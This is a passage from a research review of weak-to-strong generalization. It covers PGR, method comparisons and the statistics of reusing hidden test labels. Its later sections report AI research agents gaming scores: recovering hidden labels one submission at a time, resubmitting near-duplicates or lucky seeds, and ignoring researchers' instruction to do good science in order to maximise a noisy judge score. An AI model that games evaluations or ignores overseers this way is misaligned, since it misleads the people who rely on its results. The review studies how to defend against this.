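The method matched training on gold labels for judging maths solutions and spotting common misconceptions. Its performance gap recovered (PGR) is therefore about 1, and would still be about 1 if the teacher's labels were replaced with different ones of the same accuracy.

There is a good case for calling this success. The practical problem is to get correct answers from a model when nobody can label its outputs reliably, and a method that avoids the unreliable labels solves it. Wen, Ankner and colleagues present working without supervision as the main purpose of ICM. They also used a version of it to train a reward model, which they then used to train a chat assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average the assistant did as well as one trained with human labels, scoring higher on chat and safety and lower on maths and code. The 2026 agent experiment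 also allowed methods "with or without leveraging generalization" from the weak labels.

The opposing answer is that this is elicitation without oversight, because the supervisor has no way to tell the model what the supervisor wants. The ICM paper demonstrates the problem with pairs of poems in which the "better" poem was always the one that mentioned the sun. ICM did no better than chance, since nothing in the model's idea of a good poem favored mentioning the sun. Even fairly inaccurate labels would have given the model some information about that preference.

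A model may also answer based on the wrong concept. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, used political statements with separate labels for factual accuracy and political leaning. Even when the prompt asked about accuracy, nearly every method they tried without gold labels for the task produced answers that matched political leaning better than accuracy. On maths problems, adding a note that a character agreed with a randomly chosen solution lowered most methods' accuracy by over 10 points. The researchers did not test weak-to-strong training, so weak labels might have prevented some of these failures.

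On most standard datasets, the gold labels measure the concept that comes most naturally to the model. PGR therefore can't distinguish a student that follows its supervisor from one that would have given the same answers anyway. Researchers could test this directly by running a method twice on the same items, with teachers that label them by two different rules, and checking whether the student's answers change. Without such a test, it is safer to read a high PGR as evidence of elicitation. Elicitation may be enough for judging mathematical correctness, but not where people want something the model wouldn't guess.

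Wen and colleagues found that agents could score well on the maths and coding tasks without using the weak labels or anything the strong model knew, for example by running the code to see whether it worked. Performance gap recovered counts these gains in full, even though they come from neither oversight nor elicitation.

### PGR as a forecast for superhuman models

For tasks that nobody can label, today's PGR values are useful only as a forecast. Burns and colleagues identify two differences between their experiment and the real problem, and both probably make that forecast too optimistic.

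One is *imitation saliency*, the concern that future models will imitate human raters' errors more readily than today's students imitate a small model's. More imitation pushes PGR towards 0, so today's values are probably too high. In the experiment that put the teacher's verdict in every prompt, the PGR of even their best method for language tasks, which reinforces the student's own confident answers, fell from around 0.8 to 0.046. The test was deliberately extreme, since a real student would have to work out the verdict itself.

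A milder test gave a similar result. Burns and colleagues flipped some of the gold labels, keeping the error rate equal to a weak model's. When they flipped the labels of the longest items, students learned these errors much faster than a real weak model's errors. Human raters' errors probably also have simple patterns, such as a preference for longer or more confident replies. How much these patterns lower PGR will depend on how regular they are, which experiments with small models as teachers can't measure.

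The other difference is *pretraining leakage*. The pretraining text already contains people's answers to similar questions, but it would contain no examples of a superhuman ability. Leakage also inflates PGR, perhaps by a lot, since on seven language tasks, giving the largest models five correctly labelled examples in the prompt often worked about as well as fine-tuning them on gold labels. Burns and colleagues suspect that leakage helps prompting more than fine-tuning. If so, PGR will be most inflated for methods that rely on the student's prompted guesses, including many that ignore the weak labels.

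Pretraining also has a large role in theoretical accounts. *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) finds that even an informative supervisor cannot make up for pretraining that has not prepared the student for the task.

The image experiment avoided this kind of leakage, so it is some evidence that leakage does not explain everything. ICM also elicited an ability well beyond that of the people tested. It was about 80% accurate at guessing which of two blog posts a man wrote, while people were about 60% accurate. But web text often reveals its author's gender, so pretraining may have supplied many answers to that question too.

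## How proposed weak-to-strong methods fare across many datasets and model pairs

Researchers have been proposing weak-to-strong methods since 2023, and the results of those methods are the natural standard for judging the ones that agents find. Plain fine-tuning on weak labels usually produces a student that outperforms its teacher. Most attempts to improve on plain fine-tuning help on some tasks or models but have no effect, or do harm, on others.

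### Results on language, chess and chat

Burns and colleagues tested plain training on 22 public language datasets, on chess puzzles, and on OpenAI's comparisons of chat replies. They turned every language dataset into yes-or-no questions, such as whether a proposed answer to a science question is correct, and balanced the yes and no answers so that guessing scores 50%. In the chess puzzles, the model had to produce the best first move.

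PGR followed a different pattern on each of the three kinds of task. On language tasks, it rose as the student got larger and was often above 0.5 for the largest students. On chess, it fell as the student got larger; a student not much bigger than its teacher could recover over 40% of the gap, but students of the smallest teachers recovered almost nothing. On chat replies, PGR almost never exceeded 0.2, even when teacher and student were close in size.

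Burns and colleagues found a different improvement for each task, but none that worked in every setting. On chess they used bootstrapping, in which the teacher labels data for a slightly larger model, that model labels data for the next one up, and so on to the full-sized student. This suits chess, where small steps worked much better than one big one. In early tests, bootstrapping helped only slightly on language and not at all on chat replies. For chat replies, the extra training on the text of the replies gave the best results. For language they introduced the confidence loss, which later researchers have tested more than any of the other methods.

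Burns and colleagues also tried several standard techniques that helped little or not at all, including stronger regularisation, rewording the questions, averaging model weights over training, and loss functions designed for noisy labels. Keeping only the items on which the teacher was most confident helped when the weak labels were about 60% accurate, but not when they were 70% to 80% accurate. They did not tune these techniques carefully, so some may work better with more tuning.

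### The confidence loss

In plain training, the student's target for each item is the teacher's probability that the answer is yes. The confidence loss replaces this with a mixture of the teacher's probability and the student's own current answer:

L = CE( f(x), (1 − α) · f_w(x) + α · f̂(x) )

Here f(x) is the student's probability of yes, f_w(x) is the teacher's, and f̂(x) is the student's answer rounded to 0 or 1. The weight α sets how much the student's own answer counts. CE is cross-entropy, a standard measure of mismatch that is smallest when the student's probability equals the target.

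Suppose the right answer is no, the teacher gives yes a probability of 0.6, and the student gives it 0.2. Plain training pulls the student towards the teacher's mistaken 0.6. With α = 0.5, the target is 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.3. With α = 0.75, it is 0.15, so the student becomes more confident in its correct answer. If the student's answer had been wrong, the loss would have reinforced it too.

Once α reaches 0.5, the target is always on the same side of 0.5 as the student's rounded answer, however confident the teacher is. Burns and colleagues therefore start α at 0 and raise it over the first fifth of training, to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others. The teacher probably has most of its influence early on, while the student is learning what the task is. A student that learns the wrong task will then mostly reinforce its own errors, which may be why the loss slightly hurt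 smaller students.

The rounding also uses outside information about the share of yes answers. Burns and colleagues set the cut-off so that exactly half the items in each batch round to yes, which suits the datasets they had balanced. This usually made little difference, but it helped significantly in a few settings. On a real task, nobody may know what share of the answers should be yes, and the method doesn't extend easily to tasks with many possible outputs.

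With the smallest teacher and the largest student, the confidence loss raised the median PGR on the language datasets from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8. Plain training typically recovered about half of the gap when GPT-4 was the student, but less with this pair. The loss seems to work for the intended reason, since students trained with it copied fewer of their teachers' mistakes. When the gap between teacher and student was large, using gold labels to stop training at the best point raised PGR by about 0.15 with plain training but only about 0.05 with the confidence loss, so early stopping had less copying left to prevent.

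### A replication with open models

EleutherAI's *weak to strong* repeated the language experiments with Qwen1.5 0.5B as the teacher and the larger Llama 3 8B as the student. EleutherAI used the same 22 datasets, one of them in two versions, and added two more. After exclusions, 21 informative datasets remained, and the student beat its teacher on all 21.

EleutherAI then tried to widen the student's lead, mainly with methods that make the student rely more on its pretraining. Most of them did not help.

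- **Relabelling.** The trained student relabelled its own training data, and a fresh copy of Llama trained on the new labels. Two rounds of this produced no consistent improvement.
- **Probes.** A probe is a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations. EleutherAI trained probes on the weak labels and the activations of the untrained student, then used their predictions directly as answers or as new training labels for the student. Both did worse than ordinary weak-to-strong training overall, with very poor results on some datasets and occasional gains on others.
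- **Filtering.** EleutherAI removed the roughly 10% of training items on which a probe disagreed most with the weak label. This also did worse overall.
- **Other losses.** One variant of the confidence loss used the student's unrounded probability. Another loss trained the student only on items it was unsure about. Neither was convincingly better than plain cross-entropy.

The confidence loss itself did somewhat better, beating plain cross-entropy on 16 of the 21 datasets. But a one-sided paired t-test of whether the average difference across datasets is above zero gave p = .135. A Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which uses the ranks of the differences and so is less affected by a few extreme ones, gave p = .079. Neither is below the usual .05 threshold, and EleutherAI describes the evidence as weak.

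If each dataset were a fair coin toss, 16 or more wins out of 21 would happen only about 1.3% of the time. The other two tests give weaker evidence because they also account for the sizes of the wins and losses, and the five losses tended to be large. The Wilcoxon result implies that the losses have an average rank of about 15 when all 21 differences are ranked from smallest to largest in absolute size. The confidence loss therefore probably helps on most datasets like these, but using it on a new one risks a fairly large drop in performance for a smaller likely gain.

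This doesn't contradict the jump from 0.25 to nearly 0.8, because by EleutherAI's rough estimate, its two models correspond to sizes at which Burns and colleagues also saw little effect. EleutherAI suggests that plain training may already bring out nearly everything the student knows about these tasks, but the failure of a handful of alternatives is only weak evidence for that.

### Why the dataset is the unit

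EleutherAI's tests treat the comparison as 21 observations, although the test sets contain far more items. This is the right choice for judging whether a method will help on a new dataset, because all the items in one dataset share a teacher, a student, a training run and the peculiarities of its questions. Testing on more of them gives a more precise estimate of the gain on that dataset, but very little information about the gain on a new one.

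Suppose a method's true gain varies between datasets with a standard deviation of τ, and that measuring it on n items adds an error with standard deviation σ/√n. The standard error of the average gain over J datasets is then

√( (τ² + σ²/n) / J )

Adding items shrinks only the second term. If τ is 5 percentage points and the measurement error is 1.5 points per dataset, the standard error over 21 datasets is about 1.1 points. Pooling all the items as if they came from one dataset would leave out τ and give a standard error of 0.3 points. An average gain of 1 point would then look like three standard errors, when it is less than one.

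With three datasets, the standard error in this example is 3 points. It would take about 27 datasets to reduce the error to 1 point, which is small enough to distinguish a 2-point gain from noise.

Confidence intervals calculated over test items are still useful, but their scope is narrower. *CritICL* (2026) introduces a method that uses the typical reasoning failures of weaker models to guide a strong model as it answers. Its intervals come from resampling test items, so they show whether a gain would probably hold on new questions of the same kind.

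The same reasoning applies to model pairs. EleutherAI used one pair, so its results on 21 datasets cannot show how much the choice of models matters. In *CritICL*, failures collected from small Llama models helped a large Qwen model much less than failures from small Qwen models did, and the same was true with the families swapped. A test on a single pair, or only on pairs from one family, could miss such a difference.

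### Newer methods

Three methods from 2025 and 2026 show roughly how researchers now try to improve on plain training. One relies less on the weak labels, one learns which of several teachers are reliable, and one builds a better teacher. Gains in the table are percentage-point differences between the new method and the best competing method in the same comparison. RAVEN's gains are for the versions with three teachers, on tasks where the teachers' training data differed from the student's.

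| | Selective training | RAVEN | EnsemW2S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Datasets | 3 | 7 with a shift in the data, 3 without | 3, plus maths questions from MMLU at 3 levels |
| Model pairs | 2 | 6 | 1 in the main results; several smaller pairs on 2 datasets |
| Families | GPT-2 or Qwen teaching Qwen | Qwen, Llama, Qwen teaching Meditron, and image models | Qwen; Pythia for the smaller pairs |
| Competing methods | 6 | 7, or 3 for preference training | Plain training with a single teacher |
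| Gain | 0.1 to 2.4 | 0.2 to 2.8 | 1.0 to 3.9 |

All three methods beat their competitors in every comparison in the table, but the gains are modest, and none was tested on close to 27 datasets. Selective training won on all three of its datasets, which would happen one time in eight if each result were a coin toss.

In *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Lang, Huang and Li (2026) trained the strong model to predict whether it knows the answer to a question. When its predicted probability of knowing is above 0.8, it trains on its own answer. Otherwise it trains on the weak label, adjusted slightly towards the labels of similar questions.

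Teaching the model which questions it can answer correctly requires questions with gold labels. Lang and colleagues took these from ARC, a separate set of science questions, but did not give them to the competing methods. This difference seems to matter a lot. One variant trained the model on ARC in the same way but never used the result to choose labels. With the Qwen teacher, it achieved between about a third and three-quarters of the full method's improvement over plain training, depending on the dataset. Adjusting the weak labels towards their neighbours needs no gold labels, and by itself it achieved more than half of the improvement on two datasets and none on the third.

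The method also depends on the model distinguishing questions it can answer from ones it can't, even in subjects not covered by its training for this task. After training on ARC, it did so with an ROC AUC of 0.89 on another set of science questions, but on school maths problems the AUC was 0.48, no better than chance (0.5). The maths result conflicts with Lang and colleagues' description of this ability as generalising across tasks and difficulties.

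RAVEN addresses a different problem, that people may have to judge material unlike anything they were trained on. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues, 2025) first showed how badly plain training can do in that situation. The teacher, an image classifier trained on ordinary photographs, labelled corrupted photographs, such as blurred or noisy ones, for the student. The student ended up worse than the teacher for 11 of the 19 kinds of corruption. EleutherAI's finding that students beat their teachers every time may therefore hold only when the teacher's training data resembles the student's.

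RAVEN uses several teachers, usually copies of one model trained from different random starting points. The student first trains on items where all the teachers agree. Training then adjusts both the student and the weight given to each teacher. A teacher gains weight when its labels fit the student's developing predictions, and in most runs the most accurate teacher received the largest weight. The tests with a shift in the data included wildlife photographs from new cameras, tissue images from new hospitals, and a switch from Indian to American medical exam questions.

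Jeon and colleagues report that RAVEN increased PGR by 55% on images, 57% on text and 33% on training with preferences, in relative terms. On images, average PGR rose from 0.10 to 0.16, and accuracy from 49.7% to 51.5%. The small-gap problem is acute in one of the text results, on the American medical questions, where the teacher scored 25.7% and the ceiling was only 27.6%. RAVEN's PGR there was 0.43, compared with 0.31 for the next best method, a difference of 0.2 percentage points in accuracy.

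*EnsemW2S* (Agrawal, Ding and colleagues, 2025) trains up to five weak models in sequence, with each model's training focused on the words that earlier ones got wrong. A weighted average of their predictions then labels the student's data. The main results use Qwen2.5 models, with 3 billion parameters for the teachers and 7 billion for the student. Taught by the ensemble, the student gained 2.0 points on ARC, 3.2 on questions about qualitative relationships, and 2.1 on multiple-choice maths. It also gained when the teachers learned from easy questions and the student from hard ones. The largest such gain, on maths, is uncertain because the paper's results table implies 3.9 points but its text gives 1.2.

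Most of this improvement comes from having a better teacher. On ARC, the student's lead over its teacher fell from 2.7 points with a single teacher to 1.7 with the ensemble, and it also shrank on the other two datasets. Better labels are still useful in practice, but the students did not become any better at generalising beyond their supervision. If the supervisor is a person, improving the teacher is a separate problem.

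### Limits of refining labels

In several of these ideas, the strong model corrects the weak labels before training on them, which is called label refinement. In a common version, the strong model receives a question and some examples labelled by the weak model, then produces a new answer. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues, 2025) gives a theoretical reason why refinement can leave an error that no amount of extra data removes.

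They treat the strong model as a mixture of hidden "concepts", which could be tasks or styles of answering. The model can already answer well under each concept, and the aligned version differs only in how often it uses each one. The weak labels are the only evidence of which concepts people want. Given weakly labelled examples, the strong model in effect infers the concept behind them and answers accordingly.

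That guess is sometimes wrong. If q(k′|x) is how often people want concept k′ for question x, and P(k|x, k′) is the chance that the model takes examples of k′ for examples of k, then the refined labels use concept k with frequency

q̂(k|x) = Σ q(k′|x) · P(k|x, k′), summed over k′

If people always want one concept and the model mistakes it for another 10% of the time, then 10% of the refined labels follow the wrong concept. Refining labels for a million questions instead of a thousand doesn't change that proportion, because the model is equally likely to make the mistake on each question. The error disappears only if the examples rule out every other concept.

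In this theoretical model, plain training also leaves some error, because the trained model's behaviour is a compromise between the strong model's original behaviour and the weak model's mistakes. Somerstep and colleagues prove that a better procedure exists, which estimates the concepts separately, uses the weak labels to infer which ones people want, and takes answers from the strong model's version of those concepts. They describe it as idealised and perhaps impractical for tasks such as mathematical reasoning.

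A small experiment agreed with the theory. It compared three procedures for teaching GPT-4o-mini to answer in a particular persona, using examples from much weaker models. Plain training made its answers less accurate. Refinement preserved accuracy but only partly transferred the persona. The third procedure grouped the strong model's own outputs into clusters and trained the model on the cluster closest to the weak examples, which gave both accuracy and the persona.

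The proof depends on strong assumptions, especially that the strong model already contains the desired behaviour as a separate concept. In other theoretical models, with different assumptions, plain training works. The argument seems most relevant when people want something the student wouldn't do by default, such as preferring poems about the sun. If the task is to recognise correct answers to science questions, the student is unlikely to misunderstand it, and the leftover error may be small.

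### What happened when other researchers ran published methods

No independent replication of selective training, RAVEN or EnsemW2S has been found. The best available substitute is how older methods perform when researchers test them for comparison with a new one. Lang et al. and Jeon et al. together tested nine older methods, including simple averaging of three teachers. The table shows how often each beat plain training in accuracy.

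| Method | Language, 3 datasets with 2 teachers | Reviews and medical exams, 7 comparisons | Images, 4 datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence loss | 4 of 6 | 1 of 7 | 3 of 4 |
| Adaptive confidence loss | 2 of 6 | 0 of 7 | 3 of 4 |
| Product of teacher's and student's probabilities | 5 of 6 | not tested | not tested |
| Reverse KL loss | 6 of 6 | not tested | not tested |
| Jensen–Shannon loss | 4 of 6 | not tested | not tested |
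| Bootstrapping | not tested | 1 of 7 | 3 of 4 |
| Average of three teachers | not tested | 1 of 7 | 4 of 4 |
| Bayesian combination of three teachers | not tested | 0 of 7 | 3 of 4 |
| Co-supervised learning | not tested | 2 of 7 | 4 of 4 |

Every competing method that Jeon and colleagues tested beat plain training on at least three of the four image datasets, but none did so in more than two of the seven text comparisons. This gap is perhaps unsurprising for the adaptive confidence loss, which adjusts the weight α for each item, because its inventors designed it for image models. Still, researchers who saw only its image results would have had little warning that it would fail on text.

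The Bayesian method has the most worrying record. *Bayesian WeakS-to-Strong* reported a PGR of 0.42 for one of its students, but when Jeon and colleagues ran the method on text, the student did worse than its teachers in all seven comparisons. They wrote their own implementation, which could explain the poor results.

The reverse KL loss did best, raising accuracy in all six of the comparisons by Lang and colleagues, by between 0.4 and 2.1 points. KL divergence measures how far one set of probabilities is from another, and its value depends on which set comes first. Plain training is equivalent to using it with the teacher's probabilities first. Reverse KL puts the student's first, which is meant to make training less sensitive to errors in the weak labels. The result is encouraging because Lang and colleagues did not invent the method, although the comparisons cover only three datasets and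 one student.

The confidence loss has the longest record. It beat plain training in 24 of 38 comparisons, counting those in the table and EleutherAI's 21 datasets. Its worst result was on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, with GPT-2 as the teacher. Its PGR there was −0.11, compared with 0.04 for plain training. With a better teacher on the same dataset, it raised PGR from 0.18 to 0.33.

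These counts are only a rough guide. Many of the differences are a small fraction of a point, and the seven text comparisons, five of which involve a shift in the data, come from just two tasks. The researchers running the tests also had their own methods to promote. Jeon and colleagues searched for good settings for the competing methods as well as for RAVEN, but Lang and colleagues used default settings for much of the training, so some older methods might do better with more tuning.

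A proper comparison would run all of these methods on 20 or more datasets and several model pairs from different families, with equal tuning effort for each method. Until someone does that, it would be unfair to expect an agent's method to win on every new dataset, since no human-designed method has been shown to do so. An agent's method that beat plain training about two-thirds of the time would match the confidence loss.

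## What happens when hidden labels are scored against many times

People who design weak-to-strong methods usually publish a handful of variants. A research agent can score a hundred or more within days and keep the best. Each score depends on gold labels that the agent isn't supposed to know, so after enough submissions, scores on the test set no longer reliably measure how good a method is, even if no label leaves the scoring service.

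### Who must not see the labels

Experimenters can hide gold labels from the weak supervisor, the training procedure, the searching agent or the human who picks the winning method, but hiding them from one doesn't hide them from the others.

The weak supervisor has to label or judge items without knowing their gold labels. Bowman and colleagues relaxed this rule by showing participants the correct answer after each question. The training procedure, the code that turns weak labels into a trained student, can't use gold labels either. For example, it breaks this rule if it stops training when accuracy on gold labels peaks.

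Wen and colleagues hid the labels from their agents but returned the performance gap recovered (PGR) for every submission, with no limit on submissions, so the agents could use these scores to decide which method to try next. They acknowledge that this in effect turned their test set into a validation set, which is used to choose among methods rather than to measure the chosen one.

A researcher who looks through 150 test scores and publishes the highest is using the gold labels to choose, even without seeing any of them, and this is easy to overlook. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, found an automated version of this in two open-source systems that carry out whole research projects. Neither system used test data during training, but in both, the component that chose which experiments to report had access to test results. It favoured experiments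 that did well on the test even when their training or validation results were weak. Such flaws are hard to spot afterwards. A language model checking for four kinds of methodological flaw was right 51% of the time when given only the finished paper, and 74% when also given the logs and code.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner were more careful about this in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. Their agents searched for training methods that reduce failures such as deception and sycophancy. The researchers chose which of the leading methods to test further by comparing them on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. They then treated that benchmark as validation data and used a separate behavioural audit, which they had not used to select anything, as the test.

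### What one score gives away

Wen and colleagues' agents submitted a prediction for each test item, so an agent could recover the labels one at a time. Suppose the test has 1,000 yes-or-no items and the agent resubmits with one prediction changed. Accuracy rises by 0.001 if the new prediction is correct and falls by 0.001 if it isn't. With a gap of 0.20 between teacher and ceiling, PGR moves by 0.005 in the same direction, which reveals the label. About 1,000 submissions would reveal every label in the test set.

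On a small scale, agents identified the five test items they were least sure of and recovered their hidden labels. On a 1,000-item test, five labels could add at most 0.025 to the performance gap recovered (PGR), so the direct effect on the score would be small.

Chen and colleagues prevented this by having agents submit a trained model, which a separate program then ran on test items the agents never saw. An agent can't easily change one prediction at a time if it doesn't know what the items are. But it can still learn which models score well, and that is enough to cause the problems below.

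### The best of 150 equal methods

Chen and colleagues note that their agents' best result is biased upwards because it is the maximum of roughly 150 noisy scores. This selection bias occurs even without cheating.

Suppose an agent scores 150 equally good methods, each with a true PGR of 0.5. With 1,000 test items and a gap of 0.20, each score has a standard error of 0.07. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the highest score will on average be about 2.65 standard errors too high. The winner would then score about 0.69, nearly 0.2 above its true PGR, by luck alone.

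| Equally good methods scored | Average luck of the best, in standard errors | In PGR |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.11 |
| 150 | 2.65 | 0.19 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 0.23 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 0.27 |

The errors are usually not independent, because an agent's methods mostly train the same student and the service scores them on the same items. The part of the error that all the scores share doesn't affect which one is highest. If the errors of any two methods have a correlation of 0.75, the expected luck of the best of 150 methods falls by half, to about 0.09.

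Real methods also differ in quality. If their true PGRs have a standard deviation of τ and the scores have a standard error of σ, then on average a share σ²/(τ² + σ²) of the winner's lead over the average method is luck. Early in a search, τ might be 0.2, and luck would be only 11% of the lead. Later, when the agent is adjusting variants of one good method, τ might be 0.03, and luck would be about 84% of the lead. Small improvements late in a search are therefore much less trustworthy than large ones at the start.

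### When each method depends on earlier scores

The calculation above would apply even if somebody had written down all 150 methods in advance. In that case a standard result, Hoeffding's inequality, limits how wrong the scores can be. For k methods and n test items, the probability that any measured accuracy is off by more than ε is at most

2k · exp(−2ε²n)

Adding methods widens the margin of error only slightly, because k is outside the exponential. With 1,000 items, there is a 95% chance that all 150 measured accuracies are within 6.6 percentage points of the truth. With 15,000 methods, the margin grows to 8.2 points.

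An agent reads the scores and builds its next method from whatever scored well. The new method therefore depends on the test labels, and the inequality, which assumes the methods were fixed in advance, no longer applies. Statisticians call this adaptive reuse of the data.

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) gives a simple demonstration based on machine learning competitions, where entrants repeatedly submit predictions and see their scores. An entrant submits random yes-or-no answers many times, keeps the submissions that scored at least 50%, and takes their majority vote on each item. The kept submissions agree with the hidden labels slightly more often than chance, and the vote combines these small advantages. With 150 random submissions and 1,000 items, the vote would score about 59%, although it would get only 50% on new items. The best single submission would score about 54%, so voting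 inflates the score about twice as much as picking the best submission.

An agent could do something similar by accident. Keeping the variants that scored above average and averaging their predictions is ordinary good practice in machine learning, and several of the methods agents have found involve averaging many students.

In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015), Dwork, Feldman and colleagues ran a comparable experiment on 10,000 training items and 10,000 held-out items, each with 10,000 random features and a random label. Their simulated analyst looked for features that correlated with the label in the same direction on both sets, then combined 500 of the strongest into a classifier. It scored over 63% on the held-out set and 50% on fresh data. The classifier overfit the held-out set because the analyst had used that set to choose the features.

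A test set can support far more queries if they are not adaptive, meaning that nobody chooses a query in response to earlier answers. According to *The Generic Holdout*, n items may support a number of queries exponential in n in that case, but only about linear in n under naive adaptive use.

### Releasing less information

Dwork and colleagues designed an algorithm, Thresholdout, that makes a held-out set reusable by revealing as little about it as possible.

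1. The analyst submits a query, such as the accuracy of a classifier. Thresholdout computes the answer on both the training set and the held-out set.
2. If the two answers differ by less than a threshold, which includes some random noise, it returns the training answer. The analyst learns only that the held-out answer is close.
3. If they differ by more, it returns the held-out answer with noise added, and deducts one from a fixed budget.
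4. When the budget reaches zero, it stops answering.

With high probability, every answer Thresholdout gives is within a chosen tolerance of the true value until the budget runs out, however the analyst chose the queries. The number of queries can be exponential in n, as long as the number that overfit stays below a budget that grows more slowly than n². On the pure-noise data, Thresholdout gave a valid estimate of the classifier's accuracy. When Dwork and colleagues made 20 of the features informative, the analyst could still find a good classifier.

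A hidden-label testbed has no gold-labelled training set for the agent to use, but Dwork and colleagues point out that the first estimate can come from any source. A scoring service could hold two labelled sets, return scores on the first, and correct them only when they differ too much from scores on the second.

Blum and Hardt's mechanism, the ladder, is simpler. If a submission beats the previous best score by more than a set margin, the service releases the new score, rounded to a multiple of the margin. Otherwise it repeats the old best. With a margin of 0.05 in accuracy, the best score can improve only about 20 times however many submissions the agent makes, so the agent gets very little information about the labels. With a suitable margin and k submissions, the error in the best score is at most on the order of (log(kn)/n)^(1/3). With ordinary scores it can grow like √(k/n), which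 is much larger when k is large. A second version needs no preset margin and instead requires an improvement larger than the standard error of the item-by-item difference between the new submission and the old best.

The formal guarantees are too weak to rely on at the size of a typical testbed. Thresholdout's theorem requires almost six million held-out items to keep 150 answers within five percentage points with 95% probability, even with a budget of one. With 1,000 items and 150 submissions, the ladder's bound allows an error of about a third in accuracy. These are worst-case results, though, and both mechanisms did much better in experiments. Dwork and colleagues ran Thresholdout with looser settings than their proof requires, and the ladder had only a small bias under the majority-vote attack with 4,000 labels.

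*Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the number of test items the ladder needs grows in proportion to the number of accounts a participant holds, so nine parallel agents with a ladder each could need nine times as many items for the same guarantee. Agents that share their findings should probably share one ladder too.

The ladder also makes research harder. An agent can't tell a near miss from a very poor result, since the ladder returns the old best score for both. It also can't easily measure what each part of its method contributes, because removing a useful part lowers the score and the ladder doesn't report decreases.

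### What happened in real searches

Heavy reuse doesn't always cause much overfitting. Blum and Hardt examined 1,785 submissions by 200 teams to a photo-quality competition on the contest site Kaggle. Public scores came from 3,600 items and the final ranking from 8,400 others. The two sets of scores differed by no more than chance would explain. Blum and Hardt suggest that competitors are in effect already following the ladder's rule if they use the scores only to check whether a new submission clearly beats their previous best.

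The best evidence on agents comes from *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026). Its agents competed in 30 past Kaggle competitions, and the main measure was the average percentile they would have reached among the human entrants. Earlier agents had got worse when they ran for longer, which researchers had blamed on overfitting. Hambardzumyan and colleagues first reproduced the problem by letting agents score their own work on data splits the agents chose themselves. These agents reached an average percentile of 56.8 after 24 hours and 56.3 after 72.

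They then split the labelled data once, giving agents 80% for training, using 10% to score candidates during the search, and keeping 10% to select the final one. A separate program did the scoring, and agents saw only the scores. With this protocol the average percentile was 71.8 after 24 hours and 76.0 after 72 hours. Choosing the final candidate by its search score worked almost as well as choosing it on the unseen 10%. If agents had been fitting the search labels, the search score should have become a worse guide over time. Hambardzumyan and colleagues conclude that noise and inconsistent scoring, rather than memorization, caused the earlier decline, but they warn that true overfitting could still appear with more compute.

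This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that hiding the labels was the cause, because the protocol also fixed the split and took scoring away from the agents. A rising test result shows that the search found better candidates, but the search scores could still have been too high. Inflated scores matter more in a weak-to-strong experiment, where the PGR is itself the result, than in a competition, where the aim is to pick a good candidate.

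Choosing each final candidate by its actual test result would have gained about four more percentile points. Selection bias inflates that figure too, because it comes from taking the highest of many noisy test results, so a better selection rule would probably gain less than four points.

Other agents have exploited noise deliberately. In 2026 Arcadia Impact's alignment team ran fleets of four to six Claude agents on research tasks for about 16 hours at a time, with a leaderboard based on a held-out score. In a run on teaching a model artificial concepts, one agent decided that the score was mostly noise and submitted more than ten near-duplicates in a row. The run still made steady progress, and the researcher in charge thought it had gone well until the team examined the logs.

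A run with a less reliable score went much worse. The agents had to gather evidence for a blog post, and a language model judged each version. The agents soon worked out that the judge's scores were noisy, and eventually all of them were resubmitting the same text, hoping for a higher score. After about 150 submissions, the post had hardly changed. The researchers told the agents to do good science instead, but the agents kept following their original instruction to maximise the score. A second run with a different model ended similarly.

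Resubmitting identical work can raise the score only if the scorer is random. A service that compares fixed predictions with gold labels gives the same score every time, so an agent has to retrain its model to get a different one. Wen and colleagues also saw agents do this. In an extreme case, an agent trained models with many random seeds (the starting values for the random choices in training), kept the model with the best score, used it to train the next generation of models, and repeated the process.

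Such behaviour was rarer in the study by Chen and colleagues. A monitor flagged 39 of 1,601 attempts as cheating, and 26 of those re-ran the same model in the hope of a better score by chance. One agent described its situation as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Only one flagged attempt, a lucky re-run of a method that already worked, reached the top three for its task, and none became the reported result. The agents had explicit rules against picking lucky seeds, and they still had real improvements to find.

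Whether agents exploit noise probably depends a lot on how much improvement is still available. Once the differences between methods are small compared with the noise, rerunning a method for another random draw is the easiest way to raise the score, so agents are likely to do this more often late in a search.

### What the remedies cost

Limiting the number of submissions is a weak remedy. If the methods are equally good and their errors are independent, cutting submissions from 150 to 10 lowers the expected boost from luck in the best score only from 0.19 to 0.11. Wen and colleagues found that only extremely strict limits, around 10 submissions over hundreds of hours of work, suppressed their agents' hacks. Under looser limits, the agents budgeted their submissions more carefully and the same hacks appeared. A limit of 10 also gives the search very little feedback.

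Rounding scores helps only if the rounding is very coarse. Kaggle rounded to five decimal places, and Blum and Hardt show that this offers no protection on any realistic test set. Their attack still works when scores are rounded to the nearest 1/√n, where n is the number of test items. For 1,000 items, that is about 0.03 in accuracy, or 0.16 in PGR if the performance gap is 0.20. Coarser rounding would hide most of the improvements an agent is likely to make.

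Averaging over repeated seeds works well against lucky training runs if the service chooses the seeds and does the training. If an agent chooses them, it can try 50 and submit the best five. Suppose a method's PGR has a standard deviation of 0.06 between seeds, and the test items add an error of 0.07. Averaging five runs then lowers the standard error from about 0.092 to about 0.075. More seeds can't bring it below 0.07, because every run is scored on the same test items. Five seeds also take five times the computation, so the agent can try only a fifth as many methods.

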